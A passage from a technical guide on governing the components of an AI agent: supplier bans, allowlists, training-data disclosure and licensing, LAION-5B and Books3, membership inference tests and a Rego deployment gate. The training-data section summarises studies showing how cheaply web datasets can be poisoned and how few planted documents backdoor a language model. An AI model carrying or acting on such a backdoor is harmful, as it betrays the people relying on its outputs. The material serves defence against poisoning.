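Different offices sent different forms with different deadlines, and large contractors wrote their own versions for subcontractors. Mayer Brown saw one form so badly worded that a contractor could arguably have ticked either box. Many forms cited the federal law against false statements, so a careless answer could have legal consequences. The Air Force Research Laboratory wanted reports by 1 August and full removal by 1 September. Under the FASCSA clauses, a contractor that finds a banned product must report it within three business days and, within ten, submit a plan for dealing with it, according to an earlier note from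 Mayer Brown (2026).

If the example company took on a US defence contract, it would have to search for Anthropic in several ways:

- **Packages.** The orchestration library may install Anthropic's client library as a transitive dependency, even if the agent never contacts Claude.
- **Model names.** A company can use Claude through a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock. Its traffic then goes to Amazon, so a search of network logs for Anthropic's address finds nothing, but the model's identifier contains "claude".
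- **Other vendors.** The ticketing vendor might use Claude to summarise tickets on its own servers. Nothing in the company's inventory or logs would reveal this.
- **Development tools.** Code that a programmer wrote with Claude's help has no dependable mark to identify it.

Only the vendor can confirm what runs on its own servers. JD Supra's *Don't Panic! How Federal Contractors Should Navigate the Anthropic Designation* notes that many contractors used Claude through service providers that had built it into shared platforms, and advises getting written confirmation from those providers.

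The agent's local MCP server, mcp-server-git, is a harder case. Anthropic wrote it, but it does not contain Claude and works with any model. The Air Force Research Laboratory's memo covered all "products and services provided by Anthropic", which could include free code. In *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026), Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, said contractors might struggle to ensure that their software had no open-source code from Anthropic. Under version 2 of the company's rule, mcp-server-git would fail as soon as Anthropic left the approved list. A contractor in this position should get a written answer from the contracting officer before it removes or certifies anything.

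The department had trouble removing Claude from its own systems as well. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean news report, relays a BBC story of 5 October that the department had stopped using Claude, but later than planned because so many systems included it. One was Maven, a data platform from the software company Palantir that used Claude to sort and analyse intelligence.

### Rules based on country of origin

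Some governments restrict AI suppliers because of where they are based. The Australian government's ban on DeepSeek, a Chinese company, for example, covers its products, apps and web services. DeepSeek also publishes open weights, which an agency could run on its own machines without sending DeepSeek any data. The weights are not an app or a web service, but they could well count as "products". A program cannot resolve this ambiguity, so whoever turns the ban into a rule has to decide what the ban is meant to prevent.

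If the concern is that data will reach servers in China, the rule should test where the model runs. If the concern is a hidden backdoor or political bias in the weights, it should test who trained them, because moving the weights to another machine does not change them. A third possible rule looks only at the direct supplier's country. The three rules give different results for actual models:

| What the buyer uses | No data to China | No direct supplier in China | No producer in China |
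|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own app or API | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| DeepSeek-R1 weights from DeepSeek, on the buyer's machines | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| DeepSeek-R1 through a US cloud provider's US servers | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 by the US company Perplexity, on the buyer's machines | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, DeepSeek's version of a model by the US company Meta, on the buyer's machines | Passes | Fails | Fails |

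The first column is correct only if nothing else in the agent sends data to China. A locally run model doesn't connect to its developer, but an agent with web access could still send data anywhere.

Only the last column is adequate for a buyer worried about the weights, and it depends on the publisher declaring the base model. A supplier's country is also harder to check than its name, because a firm may be legally registered in one country, have its staff in another and its owners in a third, and download sites do not verify any of this. Having someone research each supplier once and record the result is more reliable than having a program guess from an account page.

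### What supplier evidence proves

Before it approves a supplier, the company needs evidence of who the supplier is and what it has agreed to do.

| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Namespace ownership | The publisher controls a certain account or web domain | Who the publisher is, and whether somebody has stolen the account |
| Signature | Someone with access to the signing account or key signed these exact files | Whether the files are safe |
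| Contract | The supplier has made promises that the company can enforce | Whether the supplier keeps them |
| Audit | An auditor examined certain controls at a certain time | Anything outside the audit's scope or after its date |

Namespace checks take little effort, and a program can run them. The MCP Registry, for instance, lets a developer publish under a GitHub account's name only after logging in to that account, and under a domain name only after proving control of the domain. This would help the company confirm that an entry for its ticketing server came from the vendor. It would not expose a fraudster who had registered a similar domain, so the company should get the correct name from its contract or invoices, not from a search result.

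A contract can cover things the company cannot inspect. The ticketing server's contract could require the vendor to name every model provider it uses, give notice before changing one, and report security incidents within a fixed time. The ticket classifier has no such contract, only a licence, and open-source licences usually exclude any warranty. The fine-tuner has no obligation to the company if it changes or withdraws the model.

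Anthropic had passed demanding audits. The Defense Department had given it a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and Claude had the highest level of government cloud security certification for unclassified data. These audits covered security controls, but the later dispute was about permitted uses. A company that depends on a supplier therefore needs to read the supplier's usage policy as well as its audit reports, and check whether any planned use of the agent breaks that policy.

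### The case for an allowlist and its costs

The company could keep a list of approved suppliers (an allowlist) or a list of banned ones (a blocklist). An allowlist is safer against unknown suppliers because it blocks them by default. Open-OSS/privacy-filter, the fake OpenAI model, would have passed any blocklist until somebody reported it, but would have failed an allowlist that named OpenAI's exact account. An allowlist offers much less protection against approved suppliers that cause problems later. A company could easily have approved the developer of postmark-mcp before the package became malicious.

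The first drawback of approved-supplier rules is delay. A team that needs a new MCP server may wait weeks for a review. If the company approves each release separately, security fixes are delayed too, and the agent keeps running a version with known flaws. Approving a supplier once and then checking its new releases automatically avoids most of the delay to security fixes, but it also lets a malicious release through if no scanner recognises it.

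Long reviews also favour large vendors, which can afford audits and legal staff, so the approved list tends to shrink to a few big firms. In an extreme case, the Defense Department had only one approved AI company for its classified systems in March, so it could not simply switch to another. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department was still moving the last classified work off Claude in September. The example company could reduce this risk by approving a second model provider and occasionally running the agent's tests on that provider's model. This requires some extra testing, but the company would have a replacement ready if it lost the first provider.

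Unapproved use may be the most serious drawback of these rules, because it makes the inventory incomplete. If a support worker cannot get an approved tool in time, they may paste tickets into a personal chatbot account. No component list includes that use, and the company learns about it only if it monitors its network or the worker mentions it. A stricter allowlist can therefore make the records look better while more data leaves the company. The frequency is hard to measure because people who break the rule have a reason to hide it. Staff would have less reason to go around the process if the company quickly reviewed requests for low-risk trials that use no company data.

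On balance, an allowlist makes sense for suppliers of models, MCP servers and hosted services. The example agent has only a few such suppliers, and several handle company data or influence the agent's actions. Extending the list to everyone who writes a transitive package would add a lot of delay for little protection, because reviewers would know almost nothing about most of those people.

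## Rules about training data

An approved supplier can still deliver a model trained on data the company would not accept, so the company needs separate rules for training data. Two firms trained the example agent's ticket classifier, one after the other, and the company cannot tell from their names which texts each firm used.

### Why organisations restrict training data

Copyright has been the most expensive problem so far. Johnston reports in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* that Anthropic faced a $1.5 billion settlement over its training data and agreed to destroy its collections of pirated books. A customer faces less legal risk than the developer, but may still publish an output that closely copies a protected work.

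Personal data creates a similar risk, because a model can repeat names and addresses from its training text. If a dataset contains illegal content, such as images of child abuse, merely having a copy can be a crime.

An attacker can also poison data by planting examples in it to change how the model behaves. Carlini and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023) that $60 would have bought enough expired web domains to control 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets. In a 2025 study by Souly and colleagues, 250 planted documents were enough to put a backdoor in language models of every size they tested, up to 13 billion parameters.

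Many dataset licences permit research but not commercial use, and some model providers forbid customers from using model outputs to train competing models.

### Two rules that a program can test

The rule "no illegal or unlicensed training data" is too vague for a program to check, so the example company writes two narrower rules. One bans particular datasets, initially LAION-5B (a huge image collection) and Books3 (the text of about 197,000 pirated books). The other requires all training data to have a known source and a suitable licence.

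```
Banned-dataset rule
    ancestors = every dataset and model that the component reaches
                through "trained on" and "derived from" links
    fail        if a banned dataset is among the ancestors
    pass        if the list of ancestors is complete
                and contains no banned dataset
    unresolved  otherwise

Known-licence rule
    pass        if the list of ancestors is complete and every dataset
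                on it has a named source and a licence
                that permits commercial use
    fail        otherwise
```

If a developer publishes nothing about its training data, the component fails the rule requiring known licences, but the rule banning Books3 is unresolved, because the developer may or may not have used that dataset.

### What suppliers have to disclose

The dataset cluster in the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's guidelines would supply most of the information needed to apply these rules. It has ten elements: name, description, content, identifier, digest, provenance, statistical properties, sensitivity, dependencies and licence. Provenance covers who created the data, where it came from and how they collected, cleaned and labelled it. Sensitivity covers personal, copyrighted, medical, financial and national security data. The dependencies element can record that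 one dataset comes largely from another, which helps identify datasets derived from a banned one.

None of the ten elements explicitly links a dataset to the model trained on it. A description can state that a dataset was for fine-tuning, but if an agent has two models, it may not show which one was fine-tuned. The file formats handle this better. A CycloneDX model card can point to dataset entries elsewhere in the list, and SPDX 3.0 has a relationship called `trainedOn`. On Hugging Face, publishers can name datasets in a model card's structured data, but they don't have to. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, cite a study of 32,111 documentation pages on the site, which found that only 44.2% of models had a model card.

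Two laws now require some disclosure:

| Evidence | Status in December 2026 | Most specific information it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| G7 dataset elements | Voluntary | Each dataset, with its source, licence and digest |
| Model card | Voluntary | Whatever the publisher chooses |
| EU public summary | In force since August 2025 for new models, with fines possible since August 2026 | Large public datasets and the most heavily used web domains |
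| California disclosure | In force since January 2026 | Sources or owners of the datasets, in a high-level summary |

**The EU summary.** The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training content. The exemptions for open-source models don't apply to this duty. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what each summary must contain, and the amount of detail depends on the type of source:

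- A provider must name a public dataset only if it is "large", meaning that it exceeds 3% of all the public data used for that medium, such as text or images.
- For data licensed from rights holders, the provider states only that such deals exist and which media they cover.
- Other private datasets need a name only if their use is publicly known.
- For its own web crawling, the provider lists the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. Smaller firms list 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

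The 3% threshold is high enough that a developer could train on Books3 without naming it. Books3 is about 100 gigabytes of text, or roughly 25 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process). A developer with 10 trillion tokens of public text would have to name only datasets larger than 300 billion tokens.

A firm that fine-tunes someone else's model and becomes the provider of the result reports only the data it added, with a link to the original model's summary. Many fine-tuners don't have to report anything, because under separate Commission guidelines a firm normally becomes a provider only if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The firm that fine-tuned the ticket classifier almost certainly used less than that, and a model that only sorts tickets may not count as general-purpose anyway.

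The EU's AI Office can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it will not check whether a developer used a particular work. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received requests, according to MLex's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

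California's *Civil Code section 3111*, often called AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI systems to describe their training data on their own websites. The law lists 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their size, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected them. The law firm Goodwin (2026) warns that the requirement may also apply to companies that materially modify another company's model.

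Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging the law in court, arguing that it compels speech. In March, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues, and an appeals court heard the dispute on 18 November. The appeals court had not ruled by 28 November, so the duty to publish still applies (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

### How detailed the published summaries are

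Most published summaries describe categories of data. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems together and lists public data, data from partners, data from users and trainers, and synthetic data. Anthropic's equivalent gives the size of its datasets as "billions of tokens", which Johnston believes is at least 10,000 times too low. It also states that the data "may include" aggregate consumer information, which would be true of almost any large web crawl.

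The EU summaries are longer but have similar gaps. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, had found 39 of them by early August. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had listed the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most providers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which of its dated releases they had used, so nobody can search the archive to check whether a given page was included.

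By early December, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 models that appeared to need one but had none. It had graded 64 of the summaries, and only 15 got a B or better. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got C or C+. The grades are based on the group's own list of 242 questions and measure the quality of the summaries, because outsiders can't check the data itself. Small developers such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative got the best grades, so the template alone doesn't explain the low grades elsewhere.

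A summary that names a dataset can therefore prove that the developer used it, but a summary can hardly ever prove that a developer did not use a dataset. A program that searched these summaries for "Books3" and treated no match as a pass would approve nearly every model.

A single summary may cover several models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) applies to that model and "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". Google has used one document for a whole family of models, even though, according to the AI Accountability Lab, Google trained them in significantly different ways. If an agent calls a model named "latest", the company has to save the summary with the exact model name the provider returns.

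### LAION-5B and the spread of a ban

A problem with the LAION-5B dataset came to light after other people had already built on it. LAION, a German non-profit, released the dataset in 2022 as a list of 5.85 billion web links to images, each with a caption. Developers had to download the images from those links themselves, so a digest of LAION's files identifies the list but not the images that a developer received.

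In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. Thiel used LAION's scores for unsafe content to pick out likely entries, then compared the images with digests of known child abuse material. He found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. Many links were dead, so the true number was probably higher.

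The suspected entries were about one in 1.8 million, far too few for a random sample to reveal. LAION withdrew the dataset that month. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child protection groups.

Neither step changed the models that developers had already trained. The best known of these was Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator trained on subsets of LAION-5B. Thiel recommended that sites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless those models had added safety measures. The company Runway removed its copy from Hugging Face in August 2024 without a public explanation, but other accounts still offered copies.

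If the example company wanted to add an image generator to its agent, its ban would spread like this:

```
LAION-5B ............................................. BANNED
 |
 +-- derived: English and "aesthetic" subsets ........ BANNED
 |     |
 |     +-- trained: Stable Diffusion 1.5 ............. BANNED
 |           |
 |           +-- derived: fine-tuned image model ..... BANNED
 |           |
 |           +-- derived: images it generated ........ REVIEW
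 |                 |
 |                 +-- trained: another model ........ REVIEW
 |
 +-- derived, known illegal links removed:
       Re-LAION-5B ................................... REVIEW
```

The ban applies across both kinds of link by default. A subset may contain none of the illegal images, but it stays banned until somebody demonstrates that. The program also needs a list of alternative names, because a model card might mention only "LAION-2B (en)", the English subset, which a search for "LAION-5B" would miss.

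A program that followed every link mechanically would also ban Re-LAION-5B, which was made to remove the known illegal images from LAION-5B. Whether the ban should extend to Re-LAION-5B depends on why the company banned the original. If the reason was the illegal images, the cleaned version deals with most of that concern. If the reason was the use of copyrighted pictures without permission, Re-LAION-5B has the same problem and should remain banned. The entry for a banned dataset therefore needs to state the reason, and a person has to decide once for each cleaned version whether the ban applies.

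Generated images are harder to judge because training on them does not involve the files the image generator was trained on, but may pass on some of what it learned. A sensible rule would ban generated images if the concern is poisoning and allow them if the concern is possession of illegal files.

Models can also contain other models. Stable Diffusion 2 was trained on more heavily filtered data, but it interprets the user's text with a separate model that LAION had trained on its English subset. The inventory needs an entry for that model, or a check for banned datasets will overlook its training data.

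### How often dataset licences are wrong

A complete list of datasets is not enough to check the known-licence rule, because licence labels are unreliable. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023) traced more than 1,800 text datasets used for fine-tuning back to their creators. Popular hosting sites listed no licence for over 70% of them. The licences they did list were wrong more than half the time, often because they were more permissive than the creator intended. Reading the original papers and repositories cut the share without a licence to about 30%. An automated check that searches only the download site will therefore miss much of the licence information that exists elsewhere.

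Even a correct licence label may not be enough, because whoever compiles a dataset can license their own work on it but can't waive the terms of the websites they copied. In a later study of text, speech and video datasets, Longpre and colleagues (2024) found that fewer than 33% of the datasets had restrictive licences, but more than 80% of the content came from sources with non-commercial restrictions. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern when they traced datasets back through their sources. Of 2,852 datasets that appeared suitable for commercial use based on their own licences, only 605 (21%) still did after the check.

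Whether such terms legally bind a company that trains on the material depends on the country. A program can only check whether a licence is on the approved list. For the known-licence rule, the example company should accept a licence only if somebody has confirmed it with the dataset's creator or in its original publication. It should also record the licences of the main sources.

### Testing a model for its training data

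If the developer discloses nothing, the company could try to find out whether a particular text was in the training data by testing the model. The usual method is a membership inference test, in which the tester gives the model the text and measures the probability it assigns to each successive word. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they were trained on, so an unusually high probability suggests that the text was in the training data.

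Membership inference tests work badly on large language models. Duan, Suri and colleagues tried five of them on models whose training data is public, in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024). In most cases the AUROC was below 0.6, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a test with an AUROC of 0.6 that wrongly flags 1% of unseen texts would detect only about 2.5% of the texts the model had seen.

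Some earlier tests appeared much better because the unseen texts were often articles written after the model's training ended. A test could then succeed by detecting newer topics and dates.

Testing a whole dataset is more promising, because many weak signals add up. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) combines a range of tests to compare a suspect dataset with similar text that the model has definitely not seen. The method correctly identified the training data in every part of a large public dataset, with no false positives. But its threshold was a p-value (the probability of so strong a result by chance) of 0.1, which could produce one false accusation in ten comparisons. The method also needs unseen text of exactly the same kind. An author might have unpublished drafts, but the example company has no unpublished equivalent of Books3.

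Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that this missing comparison is a basic flaw. Nobody can retrain a commercial model without the disputed data to measure how often a test would wrongly indicate that a developer had used it. They recommend planting evidence in advance. Suppose a publisher writes 1,000 random sentences, picks one at random and includes only that one in its published text. A model that was not trained on the text has exactly a 1% chance of ranking that sentence among the ten most probable of the 1,000. Such a ranking is therefore sound evidence of training, but only the data's owner can prepare the test, and only before the model is trained.

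If a model reproduces a long passage word for word, that is also strong evidence that it was trained on the passage, but a failure to reproduce it means little. Carlini and colleagues (2023) prompted Stable Diffusion with the captions of 350,000 of its most duplicated training images and recovered only about 100 of the images, or 0.03%.

None of these methods can show that the example agent complies with the banned-dataset rule. The main model's provider may not reveal the probabilities the tests need. The company has the ticket classifier's weights, but fine-tuning it to sort tickets may have removed its ability to predict text. A positive result would justify asking the supplier questions, but the company should still treat compliance as unresolved if the result is negative.

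### When regulators order a model deleted

Regulators have sometimes required companies to delete models as well as data. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has done this through settlements:

- In 2021, the photo storage company Everalbum had to delete the face recognition models it had developed with its users' pictures.
- In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy algorithms built from data that its app had collected from children without their parents' consent.
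- In 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete images from its face recognition system and any algorithms developed with them, and tell third parties to do the same.

All three cases involved a company's own data and specialised systems. Deleting a base model that thousands of others had built on would be much more disruptive, and the FTC's cases do not show how far such an order would reach. The nearest precedent is the Rite Aid settlement, which extended to third parties. By contrast, Anthropic's agreement over pirated books required it to destroy the files but not the models.

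European national authorities can also order the deletion of a model trained on unlawfully processed personal data, according to a December 2024 opinion from the European Data Protection Board. The Board expects a company that deploys somebody else's model to make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer broke the law, including by checking for court or regulatory rulings. The example company should therefore search for such rulings about each model developer and record any deletion order as it would a withdrawn checkpoint.

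### What to do about undisclosed data

The ticket classifier and the main model both fail the known-licence rule, and the banned-dataset rule is unresolved for both. The support archive supplies text while the agent runs, so the EU summary would not cover it. The company still applies the same rules to it. The archive's own tickets have a known source, but its public troubleshooting posts came from several websites, and nobody recorded which.

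If a component's training data is undisclosed, the company can block the component, accept a warranty (a binding promise from the supplier), or accept the component with limits on its use.

| Treatment | Ticket classifier | Main model | Support archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Train a replacement on the company's own tickets, starting from a well-documented model | Switch to a fully documented model, probably a weaker one | Delete every post without a known source |
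| Accept a warranty | The fine-tuner can vouch only for the data it added, and has no contract with the company | The provider can promise in the contract that it did not use the banned datasets | Nobody can give one |
| Accept with limits | Allow only labels from a fixed list, which staff can correct | Use it for internal support only, and do not publish its replies | Show a link to each post instead of its text |

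Blocking is the only treatment that removes the data from the agent, but applying it to every model would exclude nearly all of the leading ones.

A warranty about training data lets the company claim against the supplier, but it doesn't change the model's weights. It is most useful from a supplier that knows its own training data and could afford to pay a claim. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that buyers ask for statements about datasets and consider requiring updates when a model or dataset changes. Some providers already promise to defend business customers against copyright claims over a model's output. These promises don't help with poisoned data, and no contract makes it legal to hold illegal files.

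Limits on how a model is used work well when the risk comes from its output. A classifier that can return only fixed labels, such as "network", "password" or "hardware", cannot reproduce a chapter of a pirated novel. It could still contain a backdoor that marks an attacker's ticket as urgent, so staff need to be able to correct its labels.

The best treatment therefore differs by component. For the main model, the company asks the provider for a warranty that names the banned datasets, and keeps the agent for internal use. It restricts the classifier to the fixed list of labels while training a replacement, because the classifier's base model may also have been withdrawn. It deletes posts with no known source from the archive, so the agent loses a few useful answers.

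## Turning findings into a deployment decision

The earlier checks produced passes, failures and open questions about the six components of the example company's agent. The deployment gate has to combine these into one verdict of allow, warn or block, and the verdict should be the same whichever team submits the agent.

### The decision algorithm

Each rule returns pass, fail or unknown for each component. The company decides in advance whether to warn or block deployment when a rule fails, and whether to warn or block when the result is unknown.

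```
effects, from mildest to most serious: allow, warn, block

if the inventory is missing or empty:
    verdict = block, and stop

for each component in the inventory:
    for each rule that applies to this kind of component:
        result = run the rule             # pass, fail or unknown
        if the rule crashes or times out:
            result = unknown

        if result is pass:      effect = allow
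        if result is fail:      effect = the rule's setting for fail
        if result is unknown:   effect = the rule's setting for unknown

        if effect is block and a valid exception covers
           this rule and this exact version of the component:
            effect = warn

        record the component, rule, result, effect and exception

verdict = the most serious effect recorded
```

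For the vulnerability rules, the program runs the inner loop once per CVE, so an exception for one flaw in mcp-server-git would not cover the other two.

The deployment verdict is the most serious effect of any single finding. If a company added up points instead, a long list of approved suppliers could outweigh one vulnerability that attackers already exploit.

The settings for unknown results need the most thought. If unknown always meant block, no agent with a hosted component could pass. If it always meant allow, a team could pass by leaving fields empty. The example company uses these settings:

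| Rule | Applies to | Fail | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vulnerability in KEV | Packages and tool servers | Block | Warn |
| No reachable vulnerability that has a fix | Packages and tool servers | Block | Warn |
| No revoked checkpoint, including ancestors | Models | Block | Block |
| Approved suppliers | Everything except transitive packages | Block | Block |
| No banned dataset | Models and datasets | Block | Warn |
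| Known licences, for models | Models | Warn | Cannot occur |
| Known licences, for the company's own datasets | Datasets | Block | Cannot occur |

An unknown vulnerability result only causes a warning, because no customer can look up the packages inside a vendor's server. An unknown withdrawal is different because the company has only two models and can usually settle the question by naming the exact version or writing to the developer. Under the known-licence rule, missing information already counts as a failure. That failure blocks a dataset the company holds, because the company can delete a bad document, but it only causes a warning for a model, because blocking would exclude nearly all the leading models.

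### Exceptions

An exception is valid only if it has an owner, a reason and an expiry date that has not passed. This is one that the company might write for its ticket classifier:

```yaml
component: ticket-classifier
digest:    DIGEST-OF-WEIGHTS-FILE
rule:      revoked-checkpoint
owner:     head of support systems
reason:    base model's page is missing; replacement in training;
           output limited to a fixed list of labels
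expires:   2027-03-01
```

The owner is the person who has to fix the problem or ask for more time. Somebody else should approve the exception, since the owner usually wants the agent to go live. The expiry date matters because nobody has a reason to revisit an exception once the agent works.

Existing tools support parts of this. Conforma's *Policy Configuration*, the documentation of an open-source tool that checks container images in a build pipeline, shows how to switch off a rule until a certain date or for one image digest. An entry that names only a group of rules switches off the whole group for every image. Chainguard, which supplies container images, ties each exception to one policy and one digest, requires a reason, and records who created it and when. Its log keeps the policy's original result. Exceptions last until an administrator deletes them, so a company using Chainguard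 would need its own reminder to do so.

Kyverno is a tool that checks programs before they start on a cluster. The example exception in its *Policy Exceptions* matches a program by name, so a different program later deployed under the same name would also get the exception. Matching by digest avoids this but requires a new exception for every release.

Some failures should not be open to exceptions. A manager can accept the risk of using a supplier that nobody has reviewed yet, but cannot waive a legal ban on a supplier or make it lawful to hold illegal images.

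### Policy as code

Policy as code means writing rules as a program and keeping them under version control, so that colleagues can review each change and test the rules before they take effect. Open Policy Agent is an open-source program that evaluates rules written in its language, Rego. The rule's author describes what counts as a violation, and Open Policy Agent searches the data for matches.

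The example below covers exploited vulnerabilities, revoked checkpoints, suppliers and training data. `input` is the agent's inventory with the lookup results added, and `data` holds the lists the company maintains.

```rego
package agentgate

import rego.v1

# 1. Exploited vulnerabilities: block anything listed in KEV.
block contains [c.name, "exploited vulnerability", cve] if {
    some c in input.components
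    some cve in c.cves
    cve in data.kev
}

# An empty list of CVEs means "looked up, none found".
# A missing list means that no lookup took place, so warn.
warn contains [c.name, "vulnerabilities unknown"] if {
    some c in input.components
    c.kind in {"package", "server"}
    not c.cves
}

# 2. Revoked checkpoints: only a clear "false" passes.
block contains [c.name, "revoked or unknown checkpoint"] if {
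    some c in input.components
    c.kind == "model"
    not c.withdrawn == false
}

# 3. Suppliers: each one must be on the approved list.
suppliers_ok(c) if {
    count(c.suppliers) > 0
    every s in c.suppliers { s in data.approved_suppliers }
}

block contains [c.name, "supplier"] if {
    some c in input.components
    not c.transitive
    not suppliers_ok(c)
}

# 4. Training data: block a banned dataset, warn about gaps.
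block contains [c.name, "banned dataset", d] if {
    some c in input.components
    some d in c.datasets
    d in data.banned_datasets
}

warn contains [c.name, "list of datasets incomplete"] if {
    some c in input.components
    c.kind in {"model", "dataset"}
    not c.datasets_complete
}

# Refuse to decide if the inventory or a list is missing.
default ready := false

ready if {
    count(input.components) > 0
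    count(data.kev) > 0
    count(data.banned_datasets) > 0
    every c in input.components {
        c.name
        c.kind in {"package", "server", "model", "dataset"}
    }
}
```

The deployment program blocks the agent if `ready` is false. Otherwise, it applies any exceptions to the `block` and `warn` sets and works out the verdict.

Most of the traps in Rego come from missing data. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* explains that an expression that refers to a missing value is undefined, and a rule with an undefined condition produces no result. If the KEV download failed, the rule about exploited vulnerabilities would therefore flag no agents. The `ready` rule prevents this by checking that the KEV list has loaded.

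The same problem can come from an error message. In one of the manual's examples, a rule should reject a user at a forbidden location, but it builds its message with a function that needs the username. If the username is missing, the rule can't build the message and doesn't reject the user. The rules above put `c.name` in every result, so `ready` also requires each component to have a name. It checks the kind of component because a model with a non-standard label such as `ai-model` would otherwise skip the checkpoint rule.

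`every` is also true for an empty list, so `suppliers_ok` counts the suppliers first. Without that count, a model with no listed suppliers would pass the supplier rule. The training-data rule has a separate `datasets_complete` field because an empty list of datasets could otherwise be mistaken for a clean record.

Open Policy Agent's *Rego Keyword Examples* recommends a default of `false` for rules that grant access, so missing fields lead to refusal. The company should also keep a small set of test inventories, each with one deliberate fault, and run them whenever somebody edits the rules.

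### Where a gate can stand

A gate can only test information that reaches it, and every position leaves some route open.

| Position | What the gate can check | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Package installation | Name, version and digest of each package, including transitive ones | Copied source code, weights that the agent downloads later, hosted components |
| Build pipeline | All the files and reports that the build produces | Programs that somebody deploys by another route, later changes to hosted components |
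| Internal registry | Each image, package or model file that a machine requests from it | Direct downloads from public sites, copies already on the machine |
| Cluster admission | Image, settings and account of each program about to start | Programs outside the cluster, exempt areas, anything a program fetches once it is running |
| Client allowlist | Name, command or address of each MCP server | Other clients, machines without the settings |
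| MCP gateway | Tool lists, calls and results | Servers that the host contacts directly, ordinary API calls |

**Package installation** is the earliest place for a gate, so developers learn of a problem before writing code that depends on the package. The gate works only if their machines cannot reach the public package sites by another route.

**The build pipeline** has the most information. According to the talk *Conforma supply chain policy as code*, Conforma can check image manifests, signatures, SBOMs, records of how a build ran, vulnerability scans and test reports against one policy. The pipeline is therefore the natural place to apply the example company's full set of rules.

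**An internal registry** is a company-controlled store from which machines fetch approved files. Chainguard's version accepts custom rules written in Rego, but rules for container images can use only the name, version and dates of the main package. The company could block images past their end of life, but it could not write any of its four rules there, because they need other fields.

One of Chainguard's ready-made rules helps against malicious releases by rejecting any image younger than a set number of days, seven by default. A similar rule for packages might have kept out the release of postmark-mcp that copied users' emails, if somebody had noticed the code within the week. Such a rule also delays security fixes by the same number of days, so urgent fixes would need an exception.

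**Cluster admission** is the last check before a program starts on Kubernetes, a system for running containers on a group of machines. It catches images that never went through the pipeline, but some areas of a cluster are often exempt. For example, the default settings in Big Bang, the US Defense Department's collection of software for Kubernetes, exempt the area where Kubernetes runs its own services. Anyone who can start a program there avoids the policies.

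**An MCP gateway** is a program that forwards traffic between agents and MCP servers. It can check a server's current tool list against the approved digest and reject calls to forbidden tools. This suits the ticketing server, because the operator can change that server at any time. The gateway cannot check the vendor's code. It also needs network rules that stop agents from contacting servers directly. Traffic to a local server that the host starts itself does not pass through the gateway unless somebody configures it to.

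The example company runs its full rules in the pipeline and checks the resulting verdict again at cluster admission. Its own orchestration code compares the tool lists.

### How agent clients match MCP servers

Developers at the company also use ready-made coding agents, which can connect to MCP servers without going through a pipeline or cluster. Several of these agents let an administrator restrict them to an allowlist of servers.

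| Client | How it matches a local server | How it matches a remote server |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Exact command and arguments, or name | Address, with wildcards, or name |
| GitHub Copilot | Exact command and arguments, or name | Address, with wildcards, or name |
| Codex (OpenAI), as of June 2026 | Name and command together | Name and address together |
| Amp | Package name and package site, in any version | Listing in the company's registry |

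None of the four describes a way to match a server by digest. Matching by name is the weakest method, because whoever configures the server chooses its name. Anthropic warns that a name "is not a security control", since a user can call any server `github`, and GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) describes name matching as only a convenience. Cline, another coding agent, still matches local servers by their configured name alone.

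Matching the exact command can also fix the version. The company could use this configuration for Claude Code, where `uvx` is a program that downloads and runs a Python package:

```json
{
  "allowManagedMcpServersOnly": true,
  "allowedMcpServers": [
    { "serverCommand": ["uvx", "mcp-server-git@2025.12.18",
                        "--repository", "/srv/config-repo"] },
    { "serverUrl": "ADDRESS-OF-TICKETING-SERVER/*" }
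  ]
}
```

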